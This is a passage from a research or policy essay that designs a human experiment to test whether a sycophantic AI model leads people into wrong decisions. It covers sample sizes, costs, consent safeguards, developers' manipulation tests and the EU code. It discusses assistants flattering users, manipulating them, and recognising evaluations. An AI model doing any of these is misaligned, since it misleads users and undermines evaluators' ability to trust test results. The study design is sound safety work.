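The 1,250 must all have begun wrong. If each person made one decision and 40% began wrong, the researchers would need about 3,100 people per group. Ten decisions each would give about four wrong first answers per person, but these are not four independent pieces of evidence, because a careless person tends to be careless every time. If ρ is the correlation between one person's outcomes and m is the number of wrong first answers per person,

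people per group = 1,250 × [1 + (m − 1)ρ] / m

| Design | People per group |
|---|---|
| One decision each, everyone begins wrong | 1,250 |
| One decision each, 40% begin wrong | 3,100 |
| Ten decisions, four begun wrong, ρ = 0 | 310 |
| Ten decisions, four begun wrong, ρ = 0.2 | 500 |
| Ten decisions, four begun wrong, ρ = 0.5 | 780 |
| Average score, d = 0.2 | 390 |
| Average score, d = 0.2, with 20% dropout | 490 |

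Adding decisions helps less and less. With ρ at 0.2, even a hundred decisions each would not bring the number below 250.

The main result is collected in full on the first day, so dropout between the sessions doesn't affect it. For the follow-up, the researchers divide the sample size they need by the share of people they expect to keep. If they need 390 people and expect a fifth to leave, they recruit 490. A larger sample doesn't correct the bias that can arise when dropout differs between groups.

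A sample of 500 people per group, or 2,000 in all, would be enough for both the main result and the follow-up if ρ is 0.2. This covers one main comparison between groups. Testing all three, with a correction for multiple comparisons, would take about a third more people.

Existing studies are not quite large enough for the comparisons that matter here. Conlon and Schwardmann collected about 5,000 decisions in each condition, but only seven of their 30 tasks had right answers. That leaves roughly 1,200 decisions per condition, and many of the participants who made them presumably favored the right answer from the start. Luettgau and colleagues did no formal power calculation. With about 256 people in each of their nine versions, a comparison of any two had 80% power only for effects of d = 0.25 or more.

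Where the participants live also matters. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, tested people in Britain, the United States and India, and outcomes differed significantly in 22 of 24 comparisons between India and the other two countries. A developer who ran the protocol only in Britain would know little about how the assistant affects Indian users.

### Cost and the pace of releases

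The first session would take about 90 minutes. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants needed a median of 60 minutes for ten tasks, and this protocol adds a personal decision and the unaided problems. At the UK trial's rates of pay, the first session would cost £36,000 for 2,000 people at £12 an hour, and a 20-minute follow-up would cost £9,600 for 1,600 people at £18 an hour. Recruitment fees, bonuses and computing might double the total to around £90,000, excluding staff, which a developer of frontier models can easily afford.

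Time is the tighter constraint. Conlon and Schwardmann collected their data in ten days, and Luettgau and colleagues recruited 2,309 people in eight days. The main result could therefore be ready in two or three weeks if the problems and the analysis code already existed. The six-week follow-up is harder to fit between model updates. OpenAI compared the 15 August 2025 version of ChatGPT's default model with an update it launched on 3 October, seven weeks later.

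A developer could base the release decision on the main result and use the follow-up as a later check, having agreed in advance what follow-up result would make it withdraw the model. Even if a newer model had already replaced the candidate, the follow-up would show whether the first-day results had predicted regret, which is the kind of record the surrogate index requires.

### Belief, effort or trust?

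If the candidate fails, its developer will want to know why. It may have made people surer of a wrong answer, led them to check less, or made them trust it so much that they stopped arguing with it. Because the groups were alike at the start, the experiment can show the candidate's effect on each of these. It is much harder to show which one led to the wrong decisions.

The usual method, mediation analysis, multiplies two numbers:

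effect through checking = a × b

Here a is the candidate's effect on checking, and b is the link between checking and wrong answers among people in the same group. Suppose the candidate lowers the share of people who open the folder by 20 percentage points, and people who open it are 30 points less likely to answer wrongly. Then ab = −0.2 × −0.3 = 0.06, so less checking appears to account for a six-point rise in wrong answers.

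The comparison behind a was randomly assigned, but the one behind b was not, because people chose whether to open the folder. Careful people probably open it more often and reason better. If carefulness accounts for half of the 30 points, the effect through checking is only three points. The link that Luettgau and colleagues found between flattery and following advice has the same weakness.

Measuring carefulness beforehand would help, but the researchers would have to assume that they had measured everything relevant. Even a complete set of measurements beforehand isn't enough when the pathways overlap. If trust makes people both check less and accept an answer without argument, it distorts the estimate for checking, and the researchers can't treat it as just a trait people already had. The three-week sycophancy study's explanation for the fall in social satisfaction depends on assumptions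 like these.

Researchers could get better evidence of the cause by randomly selecting half of each group and requiring them to read the folder before answering. If the candidate's harm disappeared among those people, reduced checking would be a likely cause. But detecting a five-point difference between two effects takes about four times as many people as detecting a five-point effect, and being required to read a document may not have the same effect as choosing to read it. Most developers would do better to run the main comparison well and test the cause later.

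### Consent and limits on harm

This experiment deliberately lets people make mistakes that an assistant might have prevented or encouraged. On problems with known answers, participants have at most a small bonus at stake, and the researchers can easily correct their mistakes by sharing the right answers at the end of the session.

The researchers can also be fairly open when they ask for consent. They can tell everyone that some groups will use an AI system that may be wrong and may agree too readily, and conceal only which version each person has. This would probably not spoil the experiment, because most people in the UK trial said they followed the advice despite being told to treat it with caution, and the warning banner about sycophancy had no significant effect.

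Google DeepMind's manipulation study used more deception. Participants believed they were donating to real campaign groups or staking a bonus on a market simulation, but the researchers had invented the groups and the investments. An ethics committee chaired by independent academics supervised the work. Afterwards, participants had to watch a video, read an explanation and pass a quiz about what had happened. The researchers argue that inducing real harm in an experiment is indefensible, so they used fictitious supplements and funds.

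Personal decisions can't be fictitious, so this part of the protocol needs firmer limits:

- No group gets an assistant that researchers have made more agreeable than the model already in use or the one proposed for release.
- The researchers exclude decisions that could endanger someone, such as stopping a medicine or returning to a violent partner, and people in acute distress.
- A filter blocks dangerous advice, as in the UK trial, and the researchers count what it blocks as a result for that model.
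- Participants get details of where to find help, and can leave without losing the pay they have earned.

Debriefing participants could prevent the regret that the follow-up is meant to measure, but their interests have to come first. Someone who leaves the session about to sign a lease should know that the assistant may have left out the drawbacks. All four groups could get the same short list of things to check before a major decision. The follow-up would then probably understate the harm, but the comparison between the groups would remain fair.

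These limits also mean that the protocol can't test the people at greatest risk. Luettgau and colleagues write that it would be ethically very challenging to vary the severity of people's problems or the stakes of the advice. Conversation logs and user reports will have to remain the main evidence of rare and severe harm. But the model can still harm people excluded from the experiment once it is public, and an ethics committee should weigh that risk against the risk to consenting participants.

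### Tests on people

Google DeepMind comes closest to running such an experiment as part of its model testing. In September 2025, it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's rules for severe risks (Google DeepMind, 2025). King (2026) reports in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that the company bases its manipulation tests of models, including Gemini 3 Pro, on its human studies with 10,101 participants. The company has published the materials so that others can repeat the studies.

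Participants in these studies gave an opinion about a policy, an investment or a food supplement. They then either talked to a model secretly instructed to argue for one side, or turned over cards that favoured one side. Finally, they gave their opinion again and decided whether to back it with part of their bonus.

This design has a control without AI, records opinions before and after, and includes choices that appear to cost money. It also contains something like a test of agreement, because the model's assigned side sometimes matched the participant's own. In the investment task, people who began neutral or on the assigned side strengthened their view more often after talking to the model than after reading the cards. But in the supplement task, the model that was not told to manipulate strengthened such views less often than the cards did.

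But the model argued for its assigned side whatever the user thought, whereas a sycophantic assistant changes sides with the user. The tasks also had no right answers, so the studies can't show whether anyone made worse decisions. Google is mainly concerned with misuse, in which someone uses a model to manipulate other people. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) puts its manipulation assessment, which includes independent external testing, in the chapter on misuse, alongside weapons and cyberattacks. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also assesses harmful manipulation as a dual-use capability.

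The UK AI Security Institute has done the most work of this kind of any government body. A talk by one of its researchers, *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, draws on studies of nearly 100,000 people. It defines influence as a system convincing someone to do, believe or feel something they otherwise would not have. This protocol makes the same comparison, which the institute clearly has the capacity to run. A measure of influence would still need a standard for judging whether the change was for the worse.

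### Tests on outputs

The user-wellbeing tests that Anthropic and OpenAI report score what the model writes. Anthropic's standard safety evaluations of Claude Mythos 5.1 covered user wellbeing, among other subjects, using both single requests and longer conversations. The results were mixed compared with Claude Mythos 5. A separate account of Anthropic's work on wellbeing covers sycophancy and conversations about suicide and self-harm.

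OpenAI added tests for emotional reliance and mental health in October 2025. Language models grade whether each response breaks the company's policies, for instance by encouraging unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI reports that its 2026 model, GPT-6 Astra, responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests taken from real use and from people trying to provoke failures.

These tests are valuable for catching responses that no user should receive, but no user makes a decision in them.

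Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Anthropic's assessment of Claude Sonnet 5 found that the model's internal representations could largely distinguish evaluations from real use, although this had only modest effects on its behaviour. An experiment with people reduces the problem because participants write their own messages, but it doesn't remove it. Two thousand conversations about the same shop would look like a test to anyone who saw several of them, and even one might look like a textbook exercise. The conversations about personal decisions would look the most natural.

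### What the EU's code asks for

The safety and security chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires developers who follow it to always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. They must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights, and consider a model's tendencies as well as its abilities.

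According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories commit to state-of-the-art evaluations "such as benchmarking, red teaming, and human uplift studies". Red teaming means trying to provoke a model into failing. An uplift study measures how much better people perform a task with a model than without it, so it is structured like the comparison between the candidate and no AI. But these are only examples, which suggests that a developer could meet the commitment by testing outputs alone. The code also provides for independent external evaluators, who could run the protocol and keep its test problems secret.

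It is doubtful whether ordinary sycophancy counts as harmful manipulation under these rules. Google DeepMind's manipulation paper points out that the code and the EU's AI Act define manipulation mainly by harmful outcomes, and that the Act's ban applies only where significant harm occurs or is likely. One bad decision about a shop may not be a significant harm, but a small rise in bad decisions among hundreds of millions of users might be. A developer could more naturally treat sycophancy as a model tendency that creates some other systemic risk, but would then itself have to identify that risk.

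Developers don't have to follow the code, since they can show in other ways that they comply with the Act. The Commission's powers to demand information, get access to models and order recalls began on 2 August 2026, according to the timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission could use its access to have an outside institute compare a new model with its predecessor by testing both on people who start with the wrong answer.
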